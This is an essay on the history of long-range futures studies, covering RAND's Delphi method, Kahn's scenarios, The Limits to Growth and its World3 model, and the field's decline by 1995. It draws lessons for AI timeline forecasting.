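# Long-range futures studies and what their record means for AI forecasting

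## What long-range futures studies were

Futures studies is the organised attempt to work out what may happen decades ahead. It took shape in the United States and Western Europe after the Second World War, expanded quickly in the 1960s and lost much of its standing by the 1980s. Its best-known product was the long-range forecast, a statement about what will happen ten or more years ahead, such as the size of the world's population in 2000 or the date by which people would mine the Moon. Mathematicians, engineers, sociologists, philosophers and journalists all took part. They never agreed on a method, and some did not think prediction was the purpose.

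The field had several names. "Futures research" implied scientific forecasting and planning, while the American media favoured "futurology". Seefried's *Shaping Tomorrow's World*, a history centred on West Germany, reports that "futures studies" gained ground in the 1970s as a broader term that also included lay knowledge.

### Why the field began after 1945

Long-range futures studies first arose from weapons planning. After the Second World War, military planners were considering systems that would take so long to develop that they had to judge what an enemy might be capable of decades later. Rejeski and Olson's *Has Futurism Failed* traces part of the demand for new methods to this problem. In response, the US Air Force created a think tank called RAND, short for "research and development". An early question for forecasters was when the Soviet Union would have a missile able to carry out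 a nuclear attack on the United States. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 made that question obsolete. In *The Future of the World*, the historian Jenny Andersson (2018) argues that the forecasters' idea of the "long term" grew partly out of the "long range" of such missiles.

Civilian governments had their own reasons for studying the future. In his 1967 paper *The Future as an Object of Research*, Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh and a consultant to RAND, attributed the new interest in the future to planning. He wrote that planning no longer reminded Americans of communism, and that the old habit of "muddling through" had become too expensive in the face of automation, crowded cities and polluted air and water.

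The war had also left behind new tools. Operations research applied mathematics to military decisions, and systems analysis extended the approach to whole weapons programmes, including their costs, alternatives and likely development over time. Computers made larger calculations possible. In *Analysis of the Future* (1967), the mathematician Olaf Helmer, RAND's leading futures researcher, predicted that computers and central data banks would give the social sciences the kind of data-processing power that had, in his view, led to the atomic bomb.

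### The main people and institutions

Ossip Flechtheim, a Marxist political scientist and refugee from Nazi Germany, coined the word "futurology" in 1942, before most of the field's institutions existed. He soon used it in essays he wrote while teaching at a black college in Atlanta. According to Andersson, Flechtheim wanted colleges to teach the future as a subject. He wanted societies to examine where they were heading so that they could identify good futures and avoid catastrophic ones, though he did not expect exact predictions.

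At RAND, Helmer and his colleagues looked for systematic ways to get forecasts from experts, while the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn wrote detailed stories about how wars might start and end. Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute near New York, and in 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) counts the book among the most famous and respected products of professional futurism.

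In France, the political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel ran Futuribles, a project named from the French words for "possible futures". The Ford Foundation funded it, hoping for essays on the future of democratic institutions. The grant grew out of the Cold War, when American funders wanted a liberal alternative to Marxism's theory of where history was going. In *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, Andersson (2012) recounts how de Jouvenel drifted from democratic institutions towards a general theory of conjecture, and how the foundation let the grant lapse in 1967.

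The sociologist Daniel Bell led the American counterpart, the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up in 1964. Its members included the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the political scientists Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington, and Kahn. The Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, statesmen and scientists, followed at the end of the decade. It sponsored *The Limits to Growth* (1972), the field's most widely discussed study. The Soviet Union had a parallel activity, *prognostik*, with roots in the first five-year plans.

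### How the methods worked

Trend extrapolation is the simplest method. The forecaster measures something over past years, finds a line or growth rate that fits, and extends it. If a quantity starts at N and grows by a fixed share r each year, after t years it is N × (1 + r)^t. Over 35 years, it doubles at 2 per cent a year and reaches 2.8 times its starting size at 3 per cent, so a small error in the rate becomes a large error in the result. The forecaster must also choose the shape of the curve. Kahn's *The Next 200 Years* (1976) assumed that the growth of populations and economies would slow down and level off, and most of its optimism depends on that assumption.

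Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, thought that extrapolation usually gave fairly reliable results up to five or ten years ahead. Beyond that they saw no way to avoid relying on judgment, and they used the Delphi method to organise it.

RAND researchers began work on the Delphi method in the late 1940s, and one of their first questions was which American cities the Soviet Union would be most likely to attack. The method replaces committee meetings with a series of anonymous questionnaires. Helmer argued that people in meetings defer to whoever is loudest or has the greatest reputation, and that they dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public.

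The 1964 study used six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. Helmer illustrated the procedure with a question that asked the automation experts in what year a machine would be available that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150.

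1. In the first round each expert named a year. The answers spread over more than a century, with the latest at 2100.
2. In the second round the experts saw the median answer and the interquartile range, meaning the interval that holds the middle half of the answers. They could revise their own. Anyone who still fell outside the range had to give a reason.
3. In the third round they read a summary of those reasons and revised again. Anyone still outside the range had to explain why the opposing arguments had failed to persuade them.
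4. In the fourth round they read these criticisms and gave a final answer.

The final median was 1990, much earlier than before, and the interquartile range had shrunk considerably, to 1985–2000.

The significance of that shrinkage is debatable. Helmer presumed that convincing arguments had caused it, but he also observed that having to justify an unusual answer led experts without strong convictions to move towards the median, which would happen whether or not the median was right. On the scientific panel, the median date for the widespread use of personality-control drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 after the organisers rewrote the question. Gordon and Helmer suspected that some of the early spread came from ambiguous phrasing rather than disagreement about facts. Agreement at the end of a Delphi exercise is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the panel is correct. The method still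 spread widely, and RAND's critical review of Delphi refers to hundreds of published studies in the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan.

Kahn's scenarios drew on imagination more than on polling. *The Use of Scenarios* (1967) defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. The analyst starts from a believable version of the present, writes out the steps that lead to, for example, a nuclear war, and marks the points where a different decision would have changed the outcome, so that those branches can be followed too. Kahn thought the main benefits were that writing a scenario forces the analyst to deal with details that an abstract discussion would skip, and that it supplies artificial case histories where real ones are scarce, as they are for nuclear war. He reportedly took the word from Hollywood, where the studios had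 replaced it with "screenplay".

Companies changed the method when they adopted it. According to Millett (2014), *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell replaced Kahn's chain of events with descriptions of alternative end states in the early 1970s. Wilson's team wrote four versions of the American consumer market in 1980 and gave each a rough probability, while Wack's team wrote two versions of the international oil business up to 2000 without assigning probabilities.

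System dynamics, the method behind *The Limits to Growth*, uses a computer to calculate, step by step, how a set of linked quantities changes over time. Its basic parts are stocks, flows and feedback loops. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, such as a population. A flow changes a stock, as births do when they add to the population each year. The size of the population also affects the number of births, which creates a feedback loop. Ignoring deaths, a town of 1,000 people with 30 births a year per 1,000 residents gains 30 people in the first year. It starts the second year with 1,030 people and gains 30.9, and each later year it gains more than the year before.

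Loops can also work against change. In World3, the model for *The Limits to Growth*, growing scarcity leads society to invest in technology that uses resources more efficiently, but only after a delay. World3 connects many such loops between population, industry, food, resources and pollution. Unlike an extrapolated trend, such a model can produce a turning point absent from past data. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, RAND's later study of long-term policy, points out that the model can produce only the futures its builders' assumptions allow.

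### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

These methods yield three different kinds of statement, and readers often confuse them.

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, or a probability that it will. The median estimate from Gordon and Helmer's panel on war was a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years and a 25 per cent chance within twenty-five. A single outcome cannot show whether such an estimate was right, but a large set of estimates can be checked against how often the events occurred.

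A conditional projection is a claim about what will follow if certain conditions hold. The main example is the warning in *The Limits to Growth* that the planet would reach its limits within a hundred years if existing trends in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continued unchanged. If the trends change, the projection has neither failed nor been confirmed.

A scenario describes one possible future without claiming that it will happen, so it can be implausible or useless but not false. Shell's two accounts of the oil business are examples. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a publication of the US climate science programme, defines a scenario by its purpose, which is to inform decisions under uncertainty. General Electric attached probabilities to its scenarios, which made them somewhat more like forecasts.

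The distinction was harder to keep in practice. Gordon and Helmer said they were "forecasting", by which they meant mapping possible futures, rather than "predicting" a single one, and they did not claim their results were reliable. The later RAND study questions such disclaimers, arguing that the two men still saw their role as lending authority to predictions that policymakers wanted. Anyone who scores old forecasts has to decide whether to treat a dated forecast as a prediction despite its disclaimer.

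### Predicting the future or widening the choice

The field's deepest disagreement was about its purpose. Andersson describes two conceptions of the future, one as an object of science that has already left traces for researchers to find, and the other as something people create through imagination and will. RAND's work was closer to the first. Flechtheim held the second, as did the journalist Robert Jungk, who compared American forecasters to cowboys after meeting with them. Jungk and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung founded the organisation Mankind 2000 to take the future back from the experts. It complained that governments, armed forces and large corporations paid for at least four fifths of the work in the field.

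The two camps were closer than this suggests, and much of their disagreement was about who would choose among possible futures. De Jouvenel called his subject an art and refused to call it a science, but he worked closely with the American forecasters. Bell wanted to set out alternatives from which policymakers could choose. Helmer rejected the idea of a single inevitable future and wrote of many possible ones, whose probabilities people could estimate and partly change.

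The choice of purpose also affects what counts as success. If a forecast of disaster leads people to prevent it, the forecast turns out wrong. Helmer regarded this as proof that forecasting was useful. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, went further and proposed judging forecasts by how well they separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. That is a reasonable standard for a planner, but it makes a forecaster's record much harder to check.

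Rescher's 1967 paper shows the field's confidence at the time. He wrote of a "Futures Industry" at work in dozens of American institutions. He thought extrapolation was close to useless for science and technology because discoveries break with past experience, and he admitted that nobody had yet built adequate models of invention or social change. He therefore considered expert judgment the most promising tool, since an expert might notice a cause that was only beginning to have effects.

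Rescher then listed four serious obstacles: people react to predictions, chance events can have very large effects, fashions shift, and nobody knows what future generations will value. He still concluded that if the government published annual reports on society and on science and technology, as it already did on the economy, one could "confidently expect" forecasting in these areas to improve dramatically.

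Very little evidence supported this. Rescher reasoned by analogy with economic forecasting, which had improved as data accumulated. Gordon and Helmer had found almost no tested techniques for long-range work. In the one check that Helmer reported in 1967, twenty business school professors forecast economic indicators about a year ahead. In about two thirds of cases, the median forecast of those who rated themselves most competent on an indicator was more accurate than the median of the whole group. The check provided some evidence about how to combine opinions but none about whether anyone can forecast thirty years ahead.

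### AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability distribution over years. Helmer's question about the machine with an IQ above 150 was an early example, and it already raised most of the difficulties. The organisers had to define the event, and they did so by behaviour, saying the machine would "comprehend" the test if it could respond to the printed questions. A machine might do that and still lack most of what the experts had in mind when they named a year. The range from 1985 to 2000 covers the middle half of the experts' individual answers, which is different from an even chance that the machine would arrive between those dates. Each expert could have been much more uncertain than the 15-year range suggests.

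Current AI timelines, like the older forecasts, rely on expert opinion, extrapolated trends and models with feedback loops. They raise the same doubts about whether agreement among experts is evidence, whether a trend will last, and whether a model's assumptions determined its result. Rescher's first obstacle applies especially strongly to them, because a widely believed date for powerful AI can attract investment that brings the date forward, or lead governments to impose limits that push it back.

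## How the field lost its standing, 1967 to 1995

Rescher had hoped in 1967 for government reports on science and technology, and he partly got them in the early 1970s, when the US National Science Foundation began to develop science indicators modelled on economic ones. But he subtitled his 2023 essay *A Fallen Branch from the Tree of Knowledge* "The Failure of Futurology", and in it he described the decade from 1965 to 1975 as a bubble.

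### Government money and bestsellers

Rescher links the boom to what he calls the "Advice Establishment", the academics, engineers and pundits who sat on advisory boards and public commissions in every industrialised country. They supplied the guidance about the future that governments wanted as background for policy. Sweden even had a Secretariat for Futures Studies that reported directly to the prime minister.

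The subject was also popular with the American public. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), about the strain of living with rapid change, was a bestseller whose title became a household term. Bell's *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) gave the subject academic weight. Time magazine reported in 1976 that at least 400 colleges offered courses on the future. The World Future Society, started by the journalist Edward Cornish, claimed 18,000 members by then.

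### Advice the West German government could not use

West Germany is an example of what happened when officials tried to use the new expertise. In the 1950s planning had reminded West Germans of communist East Germany, but by the late 1960s politicians of all the main parties regarded it as modern and rational. In 1968 a group of researchers founded the Centre Berlin for Futures Research, with Heinz Hermann Koelle, an aerospace engineer who had worked for NASA, as its chief executive. The government that Willy Brandt formed in 1969 enlarged the planning staff in the chancellor's office and extended its planning horizon to between five and fifteen years. After Koelle gave a talk there, the senior official Adolf Theis reported that the Centre had planning skills nobody else in the country could offer, and two large projects followed.

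One was a computer simulation of West Berlin, paid for by the city and a federal reform group. Koelle and seven colleagues planned to divide the condition of the city into sectors, break each sector into components and choose measurable indicators for each component. Politicians would then set a target, a date and a danger threshold for every indicator. The computer would give a warning when an indicator approached its threshold and would simulate the consequences of decisions under discussion. The researchers meant to take the city's goals from sources such as the mayor's policy declaration, which they would split into variables. Koelle thought describing the city thoroughly enough was mainly a matter of effort.

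The other project, on planning in the federal administration, cost two million marks. It centered on a study of how civil servants prepare decisions. Four researchers spent three months as assistant officials in four ministries, observing their colleagues and interviewing them at length. They intended to turn the findings into data for an information system that would help ministers judge proposals against the government's overall policy.

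Neither project gave the government a tool it could use. The two sponsors of the Berlin simulation withdrew their money in stages, in 1972 and 1974, while it was still in its pilot phase. Civil servants objected that the researchers had no experience of administration, and they feared that anyone who measured their freedom of action would soon reduce it. Most of them had trained as lawyers and could not follow the Centre's vocabulary, which came from cybernetics, the science of control and communication in systems. Theis, who had been enthusiastic at first, complained that the Centre's texts were unintelligible. His group turned to the consulting firm McKinsey, whose approach it considered more practical.

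Some of the reasons had nothing to do with the quality of the research. The finance minister, Helmut Schmidt, opposed the Chancellery's attempt to coordinate planning with spending. By the summer of 1971 the budget could not cover the reforms already planned, and the oil crisis of 1973 worsened the shortfall. Still, Seefried finds that the researchers had raised expectations among politicians that they often could not meet. Confidence that computers and systems analysis would let governments steer society collapsed within about five years, before either project had produced a forecast that anyone could check.

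One piece of West German futures research did help policymakers. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker led a group that simulated nuclear attacks on the country, zone by zone, and estimated deaths, injuries and damage. In every scenario, West Germany had no military means of preventing an attacker from carrying out a threat. This finding supported Brandt's policy of easing tension with the Eastern bloc. But the study's design made its results likely to agree with von Weizsäcker's existing view of deterrence. The advice was useful partly because it favoured a policy the government already wanted.

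### The launch of *The Limits to Growth*

The Club of Rome wanted to influence the public as well as officials. In June 1970 it invited Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who had invented system dynamics, to its meeting in Bern. Within weeks he had a first world model. The Club then arranged $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation for a larger study by an international team of seventeen under Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows. Forrester published his own results as *World Dynamics* in 1971, but the public hardly noticed, according to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox 1976).

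The team's book was launched with much more publicity. Potomac Associates, a new research organisation in Washington, bought the rights and hired an editor and an illustrator to rework the draft by Donella Meadows, a team member and Dennis Meadows's wife. It also hired a public relations firm, whose campaign produced widespread newspaper coverage on 27 February 1972. On 2 March Dennis Meadows presented the findings to 250 invited guests at the Smithsonian Institution, at a symposium paid for by the Xerox Corporation. Piccioni notes that the date suited the Club, since two large United Nations conferences were about to open, one of them the Stockholm conference on the environment. The technical papers behind the book came out only in 1973, so for a year most readers could not examine the basis for its conclusions.

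*The Limits to Growth* impressed many journalists. Tucker (1972), in *Predicament of Man*, introduced extracts in the *Guardian* by calling it one of the very rare documents that may change the course of mankind. Dennis Meadows put sales at 2.5 million copies by autumn 1973, and later counts reach 12 million.

*Towards The Limits to Growth?* (Seefried 2011) attributes this success to doubts about economic growth that were already spreading, and to the computer, which gave those doubts apparent scientific authority. The historian Uekoetter considers the computer method the main attraction, because many people then hoped that well-programmed machines would extend human understanding. The MIT team encouraged this trust by telling readers that a computer could trace the consequences of its assumptions without error, though it also cautioned that its graphs were not exact predictions.

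Politicians took from the book what suited them. In Britain the government's chief scientific adviser, Alan Cottrell, had already compared the importance of Forrester's approach to that of John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory*, the founding work of modern macroeconomics. Edward Heath's government set up a committee on future world trends, which worried about population growth in poor countries and Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials but did not criticize growth itself. In West Germany Brandt thought that zero growth would be a mockery of the poor, but his party put "quality of life" into the title of its 1972 manifesto. Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, argued for a strong state, if necessary a dictatorship, to control population and consumption. He later left his party and helped to found the Greens.

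### The attack by economists and others

The book's sponsors were the first to state some of its weaknesses. In a commentary in the same volume, the Club's executive committee conceded that the model could include only a limited number of variables and gave too little weight to advances in science and technology.

Economists were much less polite. Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) reviewed *The Limits to Growth* in the *New York Times* on 2 April, a month after its launch. They called it "an empty and misleading work" and summed up its method as "Garbage In, Garbage Out". They objected that the team had made collapse certain by letting demand grow exponentially while capping technical progress, and had left out prices, which encourage people to save scarce materials and find substitutes. The British economist Wilfred Beckerman called the book "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense". Henry Wallich,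 an economist at Yale, also dismissed it as nonsense. One of his reasons, according to a press report reprinted in Creative Computing (1976), was that a world without growth could be stable only if people became creatures of routine with very little freedom.

In *Silly, yet important book*, McGinnis (1973) found the work silly because of the methods behind its conclusions, but important because he thought the Club's prestige would carry those conclusions into public debate and social science. A research group at the University of Sussex made the most careful criticism, arguing that using a computer gave false authority to assumptions that people had made and could have made differently.

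Opposition also came from the left and from poorer countries. Gerhard Kade, a West German Marxist economist, saw zero growth as a way for the wealthy to protect their capital. The Bariloche group of Argentinian scientists thought it would preserve Western dominance and built a rival world model. Resilience's *Cassandra's curse*, which defends the book, also lists among its opponents businesses that feared for their markets and a Catholic Church offended by the attention to overpopulation. Several of these groups objected to the book's implications rather than its accuracy.

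According to Seefried, the quarrel also damaged the rest of the field. Futures research depended on the belief that experts could understand and control social change, and the book's critics led a large audience to question that belief.

### Washington, from expansion to closure

The US Congress was expanding its long-range work during the same years. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes the office's task as giving early indications of the likely benefits and harms of new technology. By 1975 the Congressional Research Service had a Futures Research Group of five analysts, who helped members of Congress with longer-term issues. In 1978 Cornish judged Congress to be well ahead of the rest of the government in this work.

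Rejeski and Olson place the American high point in 1980. That year Toffler published another bestseller, *The Third Wave*, and President Jimmy Carter's administration issued *The Global 2000 Report*, a survey of population, resources and the environment to the end of the century. The World Future Society's general assembly drew a record attendance that still stood a quarter of a century later. Richard Slaughter, then a doctoral student in Britain, also flew to a conference in Toronto in 1980 and heard de Jouvenel and Kahn in person. In *Asleep at the wheel* (2008), he recalls coming home convinced that the subject was worth a career.

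Carter lost the election that autumn to Ronald Reagan, who wanted a smaller government, and the Futures Research Group disappeared in the early 1980s. Someone who had once run the Congressional Clearinghouse for the Future said in a 1989 interview that most people in the Reagan administration saw little need to think through future problems if the government was not going to play a large part in solving them.

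The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on 29 September 1995, after the Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994. It had a full-time staff of 143 when it closed. Closing it saved $22 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Senator Connie Mack, who helped lead the campaign against it, said that other congressional agencies or the National Academy of Sciences could do its work. Rejeski and Olson write that its opponents suspected it of liberal bias and joked that technology assessment meant "technology arrestment".

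John Gibbons, who had run OTA for fourteen years, blamed its closure on hostility to science among some members of Congress. He also saw a weakness in its neutrality, and *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* quotes his remark: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Opponents had raised very similar objections around 1970, when OTA was only a proposal, so its record over 23 years did little to create the case against it. Congress still needed such work, and since 2002 it has built up technology assessment at another of its agencies, now called the Government Accountability Office.

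### What the proposed causes explain

Rejeski and Olson give the longest list of reasons for the decline, and Seefried and Slaughter add to it. Some of these reasons fit the dates much better than others.

Of the explanations for the field's decline, weak method is the hardest to deny but the least useful for explaining the timing. The field's leaders had admitted the weakness in the 1960s, and the methods were just as weak when the field was well funded. *What we got wrong*, a review by the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), gives a later example. In 1983 an article on marriage extended the trend of the previous twenty years and warned that within fifteen years American wives aged 25 to 44 would be as likely as husbands to have or seek paid work, a rate of 97.1 per cent. The trend levelled off far below that.

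Overselling explains more of the field's loss of standing, because futurists promised results that their methods were already known to be weak at delivering. Koelle's plan to capture a whole city in indicators is a clear example. Rejeski and Olson describe an American one, in which RAND analysts joined the Defense Department in the early 1960s and designed a budgeting system that did not last. Similar methods then did badly on the problems of American cities.

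Conflicting forecasts hurt the field's credibility even before the forecasts could be tested, because readers could see that the experts disagreed. In 1976 Time set a Central Intelligence Agency warning about climate and famine beside Kahn's new book, in which he promised food for everyone and nearly endless energy. The same article reported that the Club of Rome had just decided that growth, if managed selectively, could narrow the gap between rich and poor nations, a sharp change from its position four years before. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions, as expected with conditional projections, but readers who took the projections for predictions had good reason to be confused.

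The complaint that forecasts suited the forecasters' politics is partly fair, as von Weizsäcker's war study shows. It also applied to optimists such as Kahn, whose cheerful results followed from his assumptions, but critics aimed it mostly at pessimists. Rejeski and Olson observe that economists, business leaders and politicians readily accepted Kahn's growth scenarios and rejected the gloomy work. If method had been the main concern, Kahn would have met the same resistance. Gloom did not put off ordinary readers, who bought 1.5 million copies of *The Global 2000 Report*, but it lost the field support among people who controlled budgets and gave economic advice.

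The turn against state planning fits the American dates best. It accounts for the end of the Futures Research Group and for much of the hostility to OTA. It does not fit West Germany, where a government that wanted more planning gave up on the Centre's projects.

The deaths of leading figures are a weak explanation for the field's initial fall. Of the people Rejeski and Olson name, Kahn and the designer Buckminster Fuller died in 1983, after the reaction had begun. The economist Kenneth Boulding lived until 1993 and Donella Meadows until 2001. These deaths may help to explain why the field did not recover. Slaughter's criticism of the World Future Society also concerns the later years. He describes the society as an inward-looking family business whose magazine ran glossy articles about gadgets and ignored new work from abroad. The society advertised about 25,000 members, but he found that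 the magazine's registered circulation for 2006 was 17,500. Slaughter was not a neutral observer, because the society had declined to promote a reference work he had edited, but the circulation figure does not depend on his opinion.

Among the causes of the field's decline, failed predictions matter most for judging forecasts, but the evidence that they contributed is surprisingly thin. Rejeski and Olson's example is the "leisure society" that Bell and others had expected automation to bring. Checking which predictions had reached their target dates by the time of each setback helps show how much such failures counted.

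### Which forecasts had come due

| Blow to the field | Date | Main reasons given | Could the outcome settle it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors drop the Berlin simulation | 1972–74 | Impractical, hard to understand | No, the model was still a pilot |
| Economists attack *The Limits to Growth* | 1972–73 | Arbitrary assumptions, no prices | No, the projected decline lay decades ahead |
| The Futures Research Group closes | Early 1980s | Less faith in government planning | Only for short-range forecasts |
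| *Forbes* and Steven Schnaars attack past forecasts | 1989 | Predictions that had failed | Partly |
| Congress closes OTA | 1995 | Cost, duplication, suspected bias | Accuracy was not the issue |

The *New York Times* reviewers noted that the model's first run has income per person falling around 2020 and population falling a few decades later. Nothing that happened in 1972, or even in 1995, could have confirmed or refuted that projection. The reviewers criticized the model's assumptions, which is legitimate at any date. But such criticism could show only that the team had given poor reasons for expecting a collapse, not that no collapse would come.

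Some critics who rejected the book's long-range forecasts made their own. Passell and colleagues expected controlled nuclear fusion, a virtually infinite source of energy, to be in use within fifty years. Fifty years later, in 2022, no fusion plant was supplying electricity. They also thought that the world's population, if unchecked, would probably double by 2000, but it grew by about 60 per cent. The Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* reports that Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, who spoke at the launch, expected pollution to fall because companies were already dealing with it. Few people held such statements against the critics.

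Attacks based on outcomes came mainly at the end of the 1980s. Resilience dates the turning point in the book's reputation to 1989, when Ronald Bailey wrote in *Forbes* that it had predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981. Events could contradict that date, but it held only if consumption kept growing at the 1972 rate and nobody found more gold, and the projection of collapse did not depend on it. Resilience traces the charge to the 1972 *New York Times* review, but that review gives no date for gold. It refers to silver, tungsten and mercury running out within forty years.

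In 1989 Schnaars published *Megamistakes*, a critical book about technology forecasts. Kahn's list of 100 innovations likely by 2000 was by then 22 years old, so readers could form a reasonable opinion of it. Woudhuysen (1989) reviewed *Megamistakes* in *Back to the future again* and pointed out that design critics were still promising cheap one-off products from automated factories, which Kahn had called very likely in 1967.

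Some shorter-range warnings had failed earlier, including the biologist Paul Ehrlich's warnings about famine in the 1970s, and they probably hurt the whole field. But most of the damage came before the outcomes of the long-range forecasts were known, or for reasons unrelated to them. The field's decline and its earlier popularity are therefore both poor evidence of whether those forecasts were right. Millions of people had bought *The Limits to Growth* before anyone could check its forecasts.

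### What survived, and whether anyone can test it

Futures work lasted best where it had a specific client and made modest claims. Royal Dutch Shell is the standard example. In the late 1960s a group of its planners took up Kahn's scenarios, and one of them described the work as "planning as learning". They wanted managers to rehearse events they had not thought about, so that they would recognise the early signs and react sooner. Rejeski and Olson report that top executives accepted the idea slowly, and that persuading them was harder than writing the scenarios. Because of the exercises, the company took the risk of interrupted supplies from the Middle East seriously and diversified its sources of oil before the embargo of 1973–74. It was also better prepared than its competitors when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s.

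This is good evidence that scenarios can change what managers do, but weaker evidence that they generally help. Shell became famous because the shock it had prepared for arrived. A company that spent as much preparing for a shock that never came would have gone unnoticed. A fair test would compare many companies, with and without scenarios, over the same years.

Governments outside the United States also carried on. After the Cold War dozens of countries, including Norway, Britain, Germany, Finland, New Zealand and Kenya, ran large national foresight programmes to think about their own futures. Interest stayed low in the United States. Michael Marien, who edited a review of writing about the future, estimated in the mid-2000s that authors were publishing about half as much of it as in the mid-1970s.

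The researchers who continued changed their aims. By 1975 the Centre Berlin aimed to explore possible developments and how far public decisions could influence them. Jungk developed "future workshops", in which people affected by a policy discussed their problems, invented solutions and examined how to put them into practice. Seefried describes a broad shift in the 1970s from technological forecasting towards written scenarios and public participation.

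De Jouvenel had coined "futuribles" around 1960, and nearly all the Western founders believed in many possible futures long before the field's reputation suffered, so the idea was not simply an escape from failure. Helmer, however, had wanted a probability for each future. Much of the later work kept the many futures but dropped the probabilities, and so could not be checked.

Two tests of scenarios remain. One is whether the set included anything close to what happened, but a planner can always pass by making the set wide enough. The other is whether people who used the scenarios made better decisions than people who did not. That is the right test for a company or a ministry, but few have made the comparison. Plural futures made the field useful as an aid to planning, but they did not show whether anyone could forecast decades ahead, because that requires dated statements or stated probabilities.

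## How World3 works and what its critics found

Unlike most scenarios, World3 was a set of equations that critics could change and run again. In *The Limits to Growth*, the team counted this as an advantage over people's informal mental models, because anyone could inspect and criticise the assumptions. Researchers at the University of Sussex and several economists soon did so. Some worked mainly on World2, Forrester's smaller model, whose equations came out first, so their findings do not always apply to World3.

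### Stocks, loops and delays

World3 has five main quantities, connected by about a hundred causal links: population, capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. It treats the world as a single place, without countries, trade, migration or politics. One average population represents everyone, and one pool of resources represents every metal and fuel. Its pollution consists of long-lived substances that spread around the globe, such as lead, mercury, asbestos and stable pesticides.

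A run starts with values for 1900, and the computer calculates each later step from the one before until it reaches 2100. The Yale economist Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, writes the whole procedure in one line:

Y(t) = F(Y(t − 1), Z(t), β)

Y stands for the roughly 150 quantities that the model calculates, Z for inputs from outside it and β for fixed parameters.

Two reinforcing loops produce the growth. A larger population has more births, which make it larger still, and factories produce goods that society partly uses to build more factories. Around 1970 the world's population was growing at 2.1 per cent a year, which would double it in 33 years, and industrial output was growing at 7 per cent, which would double it in ten. Deaths and the wearing out of machinery work against these loops. Food, health services and pollution affect the death rate. Income affects births, because families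 want fewer children as a country industrialises, although the team assumed that this change takes a generation or two.

The limits in World3 turn industrial growth into decline by reducing investment until it no longer replaces the capital that wears out. As miners use up the best ores, they need more capital to extract the same amount of metal. In an invented example, an economy has 100 units of capital, of which 7 wear out each year. Capital outside mining produces goods worth a third of its own value each year, and society invests a quarter of those goods. If mining takes 5 units of capital, the other 95 produce 31.7 units of goods, so investment is 7.9 units and the capital stock grows. If mining takes 30 units, investment is only 5.8 units and the stock shrinks. Growth stops when mining takes 16 units.

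Land and pollution set the other limits. The team estimated the earth had at most 3.2 billion hectares of farmable land, about half of them already in use, and assumed that cities and erosion would remove some. In the model, pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives once it exceeds what nature can break down.

Limits alone would not cause a collapse, because growth could level off below them. Overshoot also requires a delay between when a system passes its limit and when it responds. The idea comes from ecology, where a population can temporarily exceed the number its environment can support and then fall steeply (Branderhorst, 2020, *Update to Limits to Growth*). Forrester had already applied it to companies, explaining waves of hiring and layoffs as the result of managers reacting too late or too strongly to changes in sales (*Computation and the Human Predicament*, American Scientist).

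The delays in World3 are much longer. In a separate model of the pesticide DDT, the team assumed that farmers began to cut their use in 1970 and stopped completely by 2000. The level in fish still rose for more than ten years and did not return to its 1970 value until 1995. Populations can also keep growing for as long as 70 years after couples start having fewer than two children on average, because so many people are still young. Such delays do little harm when growth is slow, but if industrial output doubles every ten years, it quadruples during a twenty-year delay.

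### What the team's runs showed

In the standard run, the team assumed that people would keep behaving as they had since 1900, and that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. Industry and population grow until mining takes so much capital that investment can no longer replace worn-out equipment. Industry then collapses, along with farming and services, which have come to depend on its fertilisers, machines and energy. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls when shortages of food and health care push up the death rate. About 95 per cent of the original resources are still in the ground in 1970, so almost all the depletion happens after the years the team had data for.

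Critics could object that the resource estimate was too low, so the team doubled it. In that run, industry grows for a few more years, until pollution overwhelms the environment's ability to absorb it. The death rate rises abruptly, and the additional resources are nearly exhausted as well.

Branderhorst's thesis treats this pollution collapse as including climate change, but the 1972 model left climate out. The team discussed carbon dioxide in another chapter but did not list it among World3's pollutants.

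The team went on adding remedies, most of them from 1975.

| Run | Assumptions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Past patterns continue | Collapse as resources run down |
| Doubled resources | Twice the resources in 1970 | Collapse through pollution |
| Recycling | Doubled resources, and a quarter of the raw material per unit of output | Collapse through pollution |
| Pollution control | As above, with a quarter of the pollution per unit of output | Collapse through food shortage |
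| Higher yields | As above, with twice the harvest per hectare | Collapse through pollution |
| Birth control | Recycling and pollution control, with no unwanted births but no extra harvest | Food crisis, about 20 years later than without birth control |
| All remedies | Higher yields and birth control together | Land, resource and pollution crises before 2100 |
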